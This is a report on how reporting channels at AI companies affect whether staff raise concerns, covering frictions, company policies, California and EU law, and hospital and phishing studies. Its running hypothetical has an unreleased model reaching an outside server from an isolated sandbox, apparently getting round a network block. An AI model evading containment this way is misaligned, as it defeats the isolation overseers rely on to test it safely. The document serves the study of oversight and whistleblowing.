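# How the design of reporting channels affects whether staff raise concerns about AI systems

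## How a staff concern travels and what slows it

Staff at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often see problems first because they run the tests, read the logs and prepare the launches. A *concern* is a staff member's belief that a system, test, decision or practice may cause harm or break a rule or commitment. *Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it, and a *reporting channel* is any set way of raising one, such as a manager, a form, a hotline or a compliance team. Organisational researchers have long studied whether employees speak up. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as volunteering concerns, suggestions or news of problems to someone higher in the organisation, and silence as withholding them. Very little of this research took place inside AI companies, and how well it applies there depends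 partly on the type of concern.

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) argues that whistle-blowing is a process rather than an event, and divides it into four decisions. The observer decides whether an activity is wrong and whether to report it. The organisation then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. This division is rather coarse for a study of channels, because most of what a channel does falls between the second and third decisions. A finer division has seven steps: noticing a problem, judging it worth reporting, finding a channel, writing the report, reaching the first recipient, triage, and the decision with its reply.

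*Friction* is any burden a channel puts on the reporter. It comes in four kinds. Effort is the time and work a report takes. Exposure is the risk that others learn who made the report and hold it against the reporter. Permission is the need for somebody else, usually a supervisor, to agree before the concern goes further. Uncertainty is not knowing what will come of the report.

### One concern, seven steps

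In a hypothetical case, an engineer is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have no internet connection. On a Thursday afternoon, she reads in the log that the model requested a file from an outside server and received it. The launch review is the following Wednesday.

The first step, noticing a problem, depends on a staff member's job, her tools and whether she has time to take a second look at an odd line. Reporting channels have not placed any burden on her at this stage.

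Next she has to judge whether the matter is worth reporting. Someone may have opened the connection on purpose and forgotten to tell her. Near and Miceli expected people to report more often when they can verify what happened, when it is clearly wrong, and when it is serious or keeps recurring. So far she can be sure only of the log line. She also does not know what her company treats as reportable, and this uncertainty can slow her down, as can self-doubt. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance and other industries, whom they found through part-time MBA classes. Of these employees, 32.5% mentioned their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank when explaining why they had kept quiet.

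The third step is to find a channel. She could post in the team chat, tell her manager, fill in the safety team's form or ring an anonymous hotline. Searching takes effort, and asking a colleague which to use reveals that she has a concern before she reports it. A well-publicised channel saves her the search, and Near and Miceli thought that it also gives staff reason to think that leaders want to hear about problems and will not punish those who report them.

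Writing the report usually takes the most effort. She must reproduce the behaviour, extract the relevant log lines and explain the sandbox to a reader who has never used it. She also becomes easier to identify. If only three people had access to that log, a detailed report narrows the possible authors to three, even if she doesn't sign it.

At the fifth step the report reaches its *first recipient*, the first person or team to see it. If that is her manager, and the company requires *pre-approval*, a rule or custom that a supervisor must agree before a concern goes further, the need for permission becomes the main friction. The manager may forward the report, hold it, or ask her to wait until after the launch. Near and Miceli cite research on upward communication in which each extra link in the chain inhibited the flow of information, and the losses add up when several approvers must agree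 in turn.

*Triage*, the sixth step, means sorting incoming reports by urgency and sending each to someone who can judge it. The engineer has no part in this and usually cannot see it. A compliance officer who mistakes the log line for a routine network fault may send the report to the IT desk, where it waits until after Wednesday.

Finally, someone with authority postpones the launch, orders a fix or accepts the risk, and tells the employee who raised the concern what they decided. If she hears nothing, her uncertainty at the second step about whether reporting achieves anything becomes a belief that it doesn't, and her colleagues may come to share it. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* advises managers to explain what they did with an idea and, if they dropped it, why.

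For many people the seventh step leads back to the third. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, coded a British advice line's notes on 868 people who had raised a concern about wrongdoing. Of these callers to Public Concern at Work, 484 (55.8%) had raised it at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. They mostly began inside the organisation, and about 60% of third attempts still went to an internal recipient. People whose first report works have little reason to ring an advice line, so the sample over-represents failed reports, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips acknowledge. The share who must repeat themselves is probably lower among staff at large. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed six publicly known whistleblower cases in AI and technology and found that internal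 attempts came first there too, so this order may be more general.

### When a person reports

A simple rule puts the frictions on one scale. A person reports when

*p* × *V* > *e* + *x*

where *p* is the chance that the report changes something, *V* is what the change is worth to the reporter, *e* is the effort and *x* is the expected personal cost. Effort enters as *e* and exposure as *x*. Uncertainty mostly lowers the *p* that people have in mind. Permission can move three of the terms at once, since asking a supervisor takes time, reveals the reporter and adds a point at which the answer may be no.

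This example measures both the value of a fix and the effort of reporting in hours of the engineer's time. She would give 40 hours to have the sandbox fixed before launch, so *V* = 40. A full written case takes her 8 hours, and the company is considering a shorter form that would take 2. The table shows what she would choose under three invented sets of beliefs.

| Main obstacle | *p* | *p* × *V* | *x* | *e* + *x*, 8-hour report | *e* + *x*, 2-hour report |
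|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 12: silent | 6: reports |
| Fear | 0.25 | 10 | 15 | 23: silent | 17: silent |
| Futility | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 12: silent | 6: silent |

With the shorter form, she changes her decision only in the first row. In the second, she sees, say, a 10% chance of a setback she would give up 150 hours to avoid. That makes *x* = 15, which alone exceeds her expected gain of 10, so she would stay silent even if the form took no time. In the third, her expected gain of 2 is also less than her personal cost of 4. With the two-hour form, she would speak in the second row if *x* fell below 8, and in the third if *p* rose above 0.15.

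In general, cutting the effort of reporting from *e* to a smaller *e*′, for example by shortening the form, adds reports only from people for whom *e*′ < *pV* − *x* ≤ *e*. The number of such people depends on what was holding staff back before the change.

The evidence, none of it from AI companies, suggests that effort plays a small part in whether people speak up. Near and Miceli based their account on expectancy theory, which holds that people act according to how likely and how desirable they think the results are. They checked it against a 1981 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of US federal employees. About 80% of respondents put the prospect that reporting would work among the two most important motivating factors, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. Milliken and colleagues found that 34 of their 40 interviewees had at some time felt unable to raise an issue they thought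 important. The interviewees feared a label such as "troublemaker" (30%), damage to relationships (27.5%), and retaliation (22.5%), and 25% thought speaking up would be futile. The researchers counted effort only under futility, as the feeling that speaking up is not worth the trouble. But the interviewees were mostly describing conversations with a boss that they had avoided, and those would have taken minutes. Their answers cannot settle how much an engineer would be deterred by a written case that takes eight hours to prepare.

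There is also some reason to keep *p* and *x* separate rather than combine them into one measure of "speak-up culture". Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan pooled earlier studies in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* and found that perceived impact, which is close to *p*, is more strongly related to speaking up, while psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being punished for it, is more strongly related to silence. The correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15, even though reporting and silence are exact opposites for any single concern. The likely reason is that an employee has many concerns and can raise some while keeping quiet about others. The rule therefore describes one decision about one concern, and is a poor guide to whether someone is generally outspoken.

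Two other weaknesses of the rule are more serious. First, staff have to guess both *p* and *x*, and people guess badly. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite interviews by Rothschild and Miethe with more than 200 American whistleblowers, who almost never foresaw the consequences of speaking. Milliken and colleagues add that fear distorts the estimate, since a frightened person more readily recalls stories that confirm the fear. Second, some people report out of duty whatever the odds. An extra term on the left that does not depend on *p* could account for them, but a rule that can be adjusted to fit any behaviour in this way predicts little.

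### Misconduct, incidents and AI safety concerns

The engineer's log line could lead to three different reports. A misconduct report is an allegation that somebody broke a law or a rule. She could make one if she learned that a colleague had knowingly switched off the network block to finish the tests sooner. An incident report records an event, whether or not anyone was at fault, as when a nurse writes up a wrong dose. In hers, the engineer would write that the model fetched an outside file on Thursday. An AI safety concern is a belief that a system or a decision about it could cause harm. If everybody followed the procedure and the model found a way round the block, her concern would be that Wednesday's review will rely on tests from the same sandbox, and that those tests may understate what the model can do.

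OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) similarly separates misconduct from safety concerns, but not cleanly. It classes intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct, yet lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern.

Safety concerns are the hardest of the three to fit to a form. A misconduct form can have fields for the person, the rule and the date, and an investigator can gather documents and decide whether a violation took place. The engineer has no person to name and no broken rule to cite. Her evidence is a log that means little to anyone who does not know how the sandbox works, so explaining it raises *e*, and a first recipient who cannot follow it lowers *p*. Her colleagues may also disagree with her in good faith. The infrastructure lead might accept everything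 in the log and still think the risk tolerable for this launch, and more fact-finding would not settle that disagreement. OpenAI calls the discussion of such concerns a "high context endeavor" and prefers to have it in ordinary working meetings. When someone does escalate, reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says explicitly that it does not consider this a formal investigation.

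The older research on whistle-blowing is of limited use for understanding AI concerns. Near and Miceli confined whistle-blowing to acts the observer considers illegitimate, and treated a proposal to improve a legitimate practice as perhaps some other form of dissent. Many AI safety concerns are closer to such proposals. They also tend to lack the clear evidence and clear wrongness that Near and Miceli expected to prompt a report, so the *reporting rate*, the share of noticed problems that staff report, may well be lower for them than for fraud. This is an inference that nobody has tested by measuring the rate.

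A closer precedent comes from nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has formal routes for staff who think a technical judgement is mistaken, even if nobody has broken a rule. The NRC expects informal discussion to resolve most differences. If it does not, an employee who helps to write or review a document can formally record disagreement with it through the Non-Concurrence Process. For positions the agency has already established, the Differing Professional Opinion Program is open to eligible employees and contractors with a differing technical, legal or policy view (NRC, 2023). These routes solve the problem of the empty fields, but staff may still be afraid to use them. Utility Dive reported that a former manager of both programmes later wrote a study of reprisal and chilling effects at the agency, and that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group,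 found it troubling.

### Escalation suppression

*Escalation suppression* is the loss of concerns before they reach a decision-maker, whether through intent, fear, custom or poor design. An engineer's concern is suppressed if it never reaches the launch review, but not if the head of the review hears it and proceeds anyway, even if the engineer thinks that decision is wrong.

Deliberate suppression requires someone who knows of a concern and acts to stop it. Near and Miceli list some of the ways an organisation can do this: buying the reporter's compliance, cutting them off from information and colleagues, attacking their credibility, and punishing one person as an example to the rest. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe a sequence that O'Day observed in 1974 among employees who proposed reforms. Managers first denied the problem, then isolated the employee, then defamed and finally expelled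 them. In AI, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that, according to AIWI, an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about internal channels. Because the letter went to an outside group, it is evidence of hostility to the campaign but only weak evidence of what happens to reports from staff.

The other three obstacles, fear, custom and design, can stop a concern without such a person. Fear keeps an engineer from reporting at all, perhaps because of something that happened to somebody else years ago under another manager. Custom keeps staff quiet through what colleagues take for granted. In Milliken's study, 26 of the 34 interviewees who had held back indicated that others knew of the issue and were also uneasy about raising it, and several had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to those who spoke. Design causes reports to be lost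 when a form has no suitable category, nobody reads the hotline inbox at weekends, or a triage officer cannot interpret a log.

These causes overlap in practice. A manager who tells the engineer to wait until after the launch may be suppressing the concern, or may be following the usual practice there for a launch week. The review board cannot tell which, because the concern is missing from Wednesday's agenda either way. The right remedy depends on the cause, since disciplining a manager does not get an unread inbox checked, and a better form will not stop a manager from deliberately blocking a report.

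## The reporting channels AI companies offer and the law behind them

By January 2026, only two large AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, and Anthropic's covered only one kind of concern. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, outsiders have to rely on codes of conduct and the companies' answers to a survey. The legal requirements for reporting channels also matter because employees usually cannot enforce a company policy in court.

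### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI (2026) promises staff "accessible, safe, and low-friction ways" to raise concerns inside the company. What happens to a report depends on whether it is about misconduct or AI safety.

An OpenAI employee who suspects misconduct can tell her manager, the Compliance team, human resources, Legal or the security investigators. She can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI asks her to report even if she is unsure whether the behaviour counts as misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a policy. She gets an update within 30 days of reporting unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases,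 including those about harassment or retaliation, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has punished her for reporting.

OpenAI prefers to settle AI safety concerns in ordinary working meetings, and offers the other channels for problems that discussion has not resolved. It also asks anyone who has lost an argument to consider whether colleagues decided with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean that something went wrong. Employees can still go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time without a manager's agreement. But someone who already doubts herself, like the engineer with the odd log line, may treat the advice to reflect as a reason to drop the matter.

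When a safety concern reaches Compliance, the team reviews it with subject experts. They can pass the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal review body), or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, unless they find that the right people have already considered the decision. The review is not a formal investigation, and the 2-day and 30-day limits appear only in the policy's section on misconduct. Compliance promises to tell an anonymous reporter when its review of a safety concern ends, but sets no deadline.

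Some difference between the tracks is reasonable, since fact-finding cannot settle a disagreement about risk. But acknowledging a report takes the same few minutes on either track, so this does not explain why only one has a deadline for it. The difference also gives the engineer an odd incentive to blame a colleague. She can expect an update within 30 days if she reports that a colleague disabled the block, but not if she reports that the sandbox is unsound and nobody is to blame. Compliance may in practice answer both reports equally fast, but an employee deciding how to word hers has only the policy to guide her.

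OpenAI has an extra step for contractors, asking them to take a misconduct concern first to the firm that employs them, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. It leaves that firm to pass the concern on "as appropriate".

### What OpenAI changed and what AIWI still found missing

The three-page policy that this one replaced (OpenAI, 2024) set no deadlines. OpenAI decided case by case whether to give feedback to reporters who gave their names. The policy covered AI safety concerns only where somebody had broken a law, regulation or company policy. OpenAI referred objections about launches, research plans or strategy to the teams responsible for the subject, so a complaint about a launch could go back to the people running it.

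AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the central role for Compliance, because the old policy had relied heavily on Legal, whose duty is to protect the company. It also welcomed the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines, but did not mention that the deadlines are part of the misconduct track.

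AIWI found many remaining gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not say how independent Compliance is of Legal, human resources and executives. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. Only the appendix for the European Union (EU) requires the company to get a reporter's consent before revealing their identity beyond authorised staff. OpenAI does not indicate that it measures how well the system works, and nothing in the policy makes its promises against retaliation binding beyond what statutes already require. AIWI concluded that these gaps might deter well-informed insiders from using the channel, especially to report concerns about senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

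AIWI campaigns for changes of this kind. It assessed the policy's wording, which may differ from how OpenAI applies the policy. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the criticisms arrived, so outsiders cannot tell how much the criticisms influenced the revision.

Two smaller changes affect reporters in opposite ways. The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The main text of the new policy has no such ban, although OpenAI now says that it cannot access the metadata of anonymous Integrity Line reports. In the 2024 policy, OpenAI also asked reporters not to conduct their own review or investigation. The main text no longer includes that request, which helps an engineer who has to reproduce a fault before anyone will believe it exists.

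### Anthropic's line for breaches of its scaling policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's behaviour go to Anthropic's president. Anthropic had not published its separate policies on other misconduct and breaches of law.

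The officer in charge of the scaling policy, who receives these reports first, should be able to understand a technical report about it without much explanation, so the reporter has less to write and a better chance that the report will lead to action. But many such reports will question decisions in the officer's own area, and only reports about his personal conduct clearly go to someone else. OpenAI's Compliance team is further from the research and has to ask experts what a report means. Neither company has published evidence on which arrangement staff trust more.

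Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, lists three main channels for safety-related concerns. Staff can use an emergency alert system for incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services harmfully, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous line for possible RSP violations. These roughly match the distinction between incidents, safety concerns and misconduct. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous but cannot point to a broken commitment seems to belong in the forum, and Anthropic describes only the RSP line as anonymous.

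The scope of that line can also change when Anthropic revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. The company uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under California law. The hub contains no guidance on which channel to use for a breach of that framework that does not also breach the scaling policy.

According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. Anthropic has shared some information about the system's use in a review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but has not committed to publishing usage figures regularly.

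### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Most public information about the other companies comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered its questions on whistleblowing. The survey predates both Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision, and nobody has checked the answers against practice. The self-ratings for independence are weak evidence about any one company because all four chose the highest, saying that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval.

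xAI's policy, which is not public, covers violations of law but none of the wider safety concerns on the institute's list. It allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and xAI reported no timelines for replying. Google DeepMind, whose policy is also not public, reported that it covers every category of concern. It also appears to be the company that promised to acknowledge reports within 7 days, send updates within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and that gives staff the right to go to the board or to regulators if it misses a deadline. If so, its staff have stronger written terms than OpenAI's.

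Google DeepMind said in its survey response that its policy was public and pointed to Google's Code of Conduct. But the Future of Life Institute, in its own review of company documents, counted both Google DeepMind and Meta as having no public whistleblowing policy. Meta's integrity line is publicly available, and its Code of Conduct describes ways to raise concerns, prohibits retaliation and mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the institute could not find that policy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

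The survey's question on external reporting covered regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies. The 2026 policy likewise protects reports to outside authorities. The difference mattered later in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

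AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get these policies published. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, distinguishes publishing a policy from publishing results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people who reported concerns later left the company. It found no major AI company that published results. A 2024 study it cites found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

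AIWI also interviewed current and former AI insiders and reports that a large share did not know of their company's internal system or did not understand it. At least one former insider said managers would automatically learn if an employee took whistleblowing training. If so, an employee risks some exposure just by learning about the channel. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people willing to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually distrustful, so these accounts cannot show how common these problems are.

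### What California requires of a channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates companies' internal reporting channels. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out the act's terms for laboratory staff. The act applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as large developers and must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Each month, they must tell the reporter how the investigation stands and what they have done in response. A company can hardly send these updates to an anonymous reporter unless its system carries messages both ways, as OpenAI's Integrity Line does.

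According to AIWI, the act also requires quarterly reports to officers and directors on the channel's use, notice to staff of their rights, and a separate route for allegations against senior leaders. AIWI could not find explicit commitments to these measures or to the monthly updates in OpenAI's policy, but acknowledged that the company might do these things anyway.

Only *covered employees*, those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, have the right to use this process. The engineer testing a model in a sandbox probably qualifies if the tests are part of the company's risk assessment, but a product engineer who reads the same log may not. According to Transformer, SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose. AIWI praised OpenAI for not limiting its Integrity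 Line to covered employees.

For a concern to qualify, a covered employee must also believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of the ways the act lists, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control. Ganz and Koch would drop that list because the next serious danger may not be on it.

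The engineer would struggle to meet this test, because one file fetched from an outside server falls far short of 50 deaths. She may have a better argument under the other heading. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and keep the commitments in it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework commits the company to testing dangerous models in isolation, a leaking sandbox may violate the act. Staff can therefore report some safety concerns as violations of the law, but only when they involve commitments the company chose to write down. Clearer commitments give staff more to report.

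### Whether the law protects someone who reports internally

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws did little for the 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed an open letter in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. New York is one of a few states whose general whistleblower law also covers reports of dangers to public health and safety.

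In California, SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who make a qualifying disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A post in the team chat might not reach any of these people. An older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee in the state who reasonably believes that the employer has broken a law, including SB 53. It applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job. Ganz and Koch say that other states do not protect such "duty speech" consistently, so safety testers could face the argument that they were only doing their jobs.

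Federal securities law gives employees more protection if they report outside the company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an executive had lost his job after reporting suspected violations to senior management. The Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, which allow double back pay, protect only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who follows company advice and reports only internally therefore lacks that protection, even when the concern is a securities violation.

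AIWI warns that internal reporting may raise the risk of retaliation. It says that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who first reported internally. That figure is high partly because most people report internally first anyway. Of those who received SEC awards in 2021, 75% had done so. If both percentages described the same population, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest (95/75 divided by 5/25). The percentages describe different groups, so this is only a rough guide. The gap may also arise because employers find it hard to punish people whose only report went confidentially to a regulator.

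Retaliation can cost staff at AI companies a lot of money because so much of their pay is equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Existing statutes do not explicitly say that a worker who wins a retaliation case can recover lost equity, although courts have sometimes allowed it. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country. AIWI suggests consulting a lawyer before raising a serious concern, even through an internal channel, as do Kodama and Chen. This advice is sensible, but it gives staff more to do before they can report.

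A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced it in May 2025, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

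Another federal proposal could weaken the state rules. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated would override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, including duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. He does not list staff reporting channels among the duties it would override. But if companies no longer had to publish safety plans, staff would lose the written commitments that let them present a safety concern as a breach of law.

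### European deadlines and the AI Office's tool

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months. It guarantees *confidential reporting*, in which the recipient knows the reporter's identity and agrees not to share it. Member states decide whether companies must also accept *anonymous reporting*, in which the recipient does not learn who the reporter is. The directive protects former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers as well as current staff.

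The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. According to Kodama and Chen, employees on EU contracts have enforceable protection from August 2026. Before then, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, had agreed to keep channels for raising concerns, tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliate against anyone who reports systemic risks to the authorities. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance in other ways.

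Staff can also report outside the company. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in late 2025. Under the directive, a person may use an external channel without first trying an internal one.

### Which frictions the rules reduce

The deadlines do little for an urgent concern like the engineer's. She has six days, from Thursday to Wednesday, before the launch review. If OpenAI's misconduct track applied, she would get an acknowledgement by Monday and an update about three and a half weeks after the review. Under the EU rules, the acknowledgement would be due the day after the review, and feedback could take another three months. SB 53 would entitle her to an update within about a month. The rules prevent months of silence, but none of them requires anyone to look at her report before the launch.

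Over a longer period, monthly answers do reduce uncertainty, because staff who see colleagues receive them have less reason to think reports are ignored. However, a company can satisfy the duty by saying only that the investigation continues. Quarterly reports to directors give a concern another chance to reach someone with authority, which may help more with a recurring fault than with a launch next week.

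Anonymous reporting lines and bans on retaliation reduce the risk to staff who report a concern, but they cannot help much if the evidence is a log that only three people could access, because the reporter is then easy to identify. The lines also let staff bypass a manager who would rather wait. But OpenAI still steers staff towards raising safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, and a team can treat that preference as a rule.

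The law does almost nothing to reduce the effort of reporting. California requires a "reasonable" process but does not limit how much a reporter must write or prove, and neither the monthly updates nor the EU deadlines ensure that the first person to receive a report can understand a sandbox log. Ganz and Koch want government agencies that receive AI disclosures to have technical expertise, but do not ask the same of companies' internal channels. The legal thresholds may even add work, since an employee now has to decide whether she is a covered employee and whether her concern is catastrophic enough to qualify.

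The table shows what is publicly known about each company's arrangements. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come mainly from the survey, which predates SB 53's duties. The word "apparently" marks answers that are hard to assign to a company with certainty.

| Company | Channels | First recipient | Anonymity | Deadlines | Published statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Working meetings, managers, Compliance, Integrity Line | Compliance, for escalated safety concerns | Yes, with two-way messages | Misconduct: 2 business days and 30 days; safety concerns: none stated | None |
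| Anthropic | Emergency alerts, concern forum, line for RSP breaches | Responsible Scaling Officer, for RSP breaches | Yes, for RSP breaches | Apparently left the survey question blank | No regular figures; some information in a review with METR |
| Google DeepMind | Channels in Google's Code of Conduct, unpublished internal policies | Apparently a choice that includes the board, Compliance and an ethics officer | Yes, with technical safeguards | Apparently 7, 30 and 90 days | None |
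| Meta | Channels in its Code of Conduct, integrity line | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |
| xAI | Unpublished policy | Apparently a manager, Legal or human resources | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | None | None |

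## How much work a report takes, from one click to a written case

The law lets each company decide how much work a report takes, so the engineer with the odd log line might be able to report it with a button in her log viewer, or she might have to search the intranet for a form with sixteen fields. Researchers have studied easy and laborious routes in hospitals, in one large company's email system and on social networks, and one of them checked whether corporate hotlines work at all. None of these studies took place at an AI company. Many are also weakened because whoever made reporting easier changed something else at the same time.

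### Shorter forms in hospitals

Hospital staff often cite the reporting form as a reason for not reporting mistakes. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, a survey of healthcare professionals, 30.3% said that long, complex incident forms discouraged them from reporting, and 31.3% said that a lack of feedback did. Effort probably matters more for these reports than for the conversations that Milliken's interviewees described avoiding, because staff have to write the reports.

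The survey cannot show how many more reports a shorter form would bring in. In the past 12 months, 77.4% of respondents had filed no reports, and some of them may have had nothing to report. Others may have blamed the form because that was easier than admitting they feared a supervisor.

*Speak Up For Safety* describes a hospital that introduced an optional incident form with seven fields, alongside its original form with 16. Over 24 months, the number of short forms rose from 0.96 to 7.38 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient spending one day in hospital). This almost eightfold increase exaggerates the effect, because the hospital started with a pilot in its paediatric intensive care unit and added other units later, and because staff could use the short form for incidents they would otherwise have reported on the long one. The total number of reports is more informative,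 and its monthly median rose from 188 to 220, or 17%.

Even the 17% increase was not all due to the form. Hospital leaders and safety nurses announced the form across the institution, and the hospital added material on reporting to its error-prevention training, which coincided with the most notable increase. The study had no comparison group, and nobody knows how many incidents occurred each month, so the share of incidents reported may have risen by more or less than 17%.

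A comparison group solves only part of this problem. Evans and colleagues ran a controlled trial in two Australian regional hospitals, where ten units received a set of changes and ten did not. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review, lists the changes as intense education, a range of ways to report, changes in how the hospitals managed reports, and more feedback. A difference between the groups could show that the whole set worked, but not that easier reporting was responsible. The trial also used non-equivalent groups, so the units may have differed from the start.

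Managers have good reason to make several changes at once, because they want more reports and do not much mind which change produces them. *Improving error reporting at the ICU* (Rouw and van Galen, 2015) describes an Amsterdam intensive care unit where staff reported fewer than 100 incidents in 2009. The unit promoted blame-free reporting, listed current risks on a whiteboard, sent out quarterly reports and reorganised how it handled incidents. A hospital that wanted to know what a shorter form achieves alone could give every unit the same training and feedback, but give the shorter form to only half of them. An AI company with several research teams could do the same.

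### A button for suspicious emails

Reporting by button takes almost no effort, and the best evidence on it comes from research on phishing emails, which trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a company of more than 56,000 people whose business includes logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees eight fake phishing emails at random times. Employees could click a button in their email program to report any suspicious message, and tick a checkbox next to it to admit that they had already opened the link or attachment.

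Over 15 months, 4,260 of the participants (29%) reported at least one email. Together they reported 11,035 of the 117,864 fake emails, or about 9%. Many recipients will not have opened the email or seen anything wrong with it, so the other 91% cannot all count as staff keeping quiet about a concern. Two-thirds of the participants also saw a warning at the top of the fake emails, which may have prompted some of the reports. Noticing clearly made a difference. With the same button, employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the fake emails they received, while those who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%.

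Lain and colleagues found no decline in reports over the 15 months, and about a quarter of another 6,300 employees, who had the button but were not in the experiment, also used it. But 90% of those who reported anything sent six reports or fewer. The study is therefore good evidence that a large workforce will keep making occasional reports, but weaker evidence on whether someone who sees a problem every week would tire of reporting it.

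About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of the email's delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. A written case would take longer, and for an engineer with six days until a launch review, speed may be worth some loss of detail.

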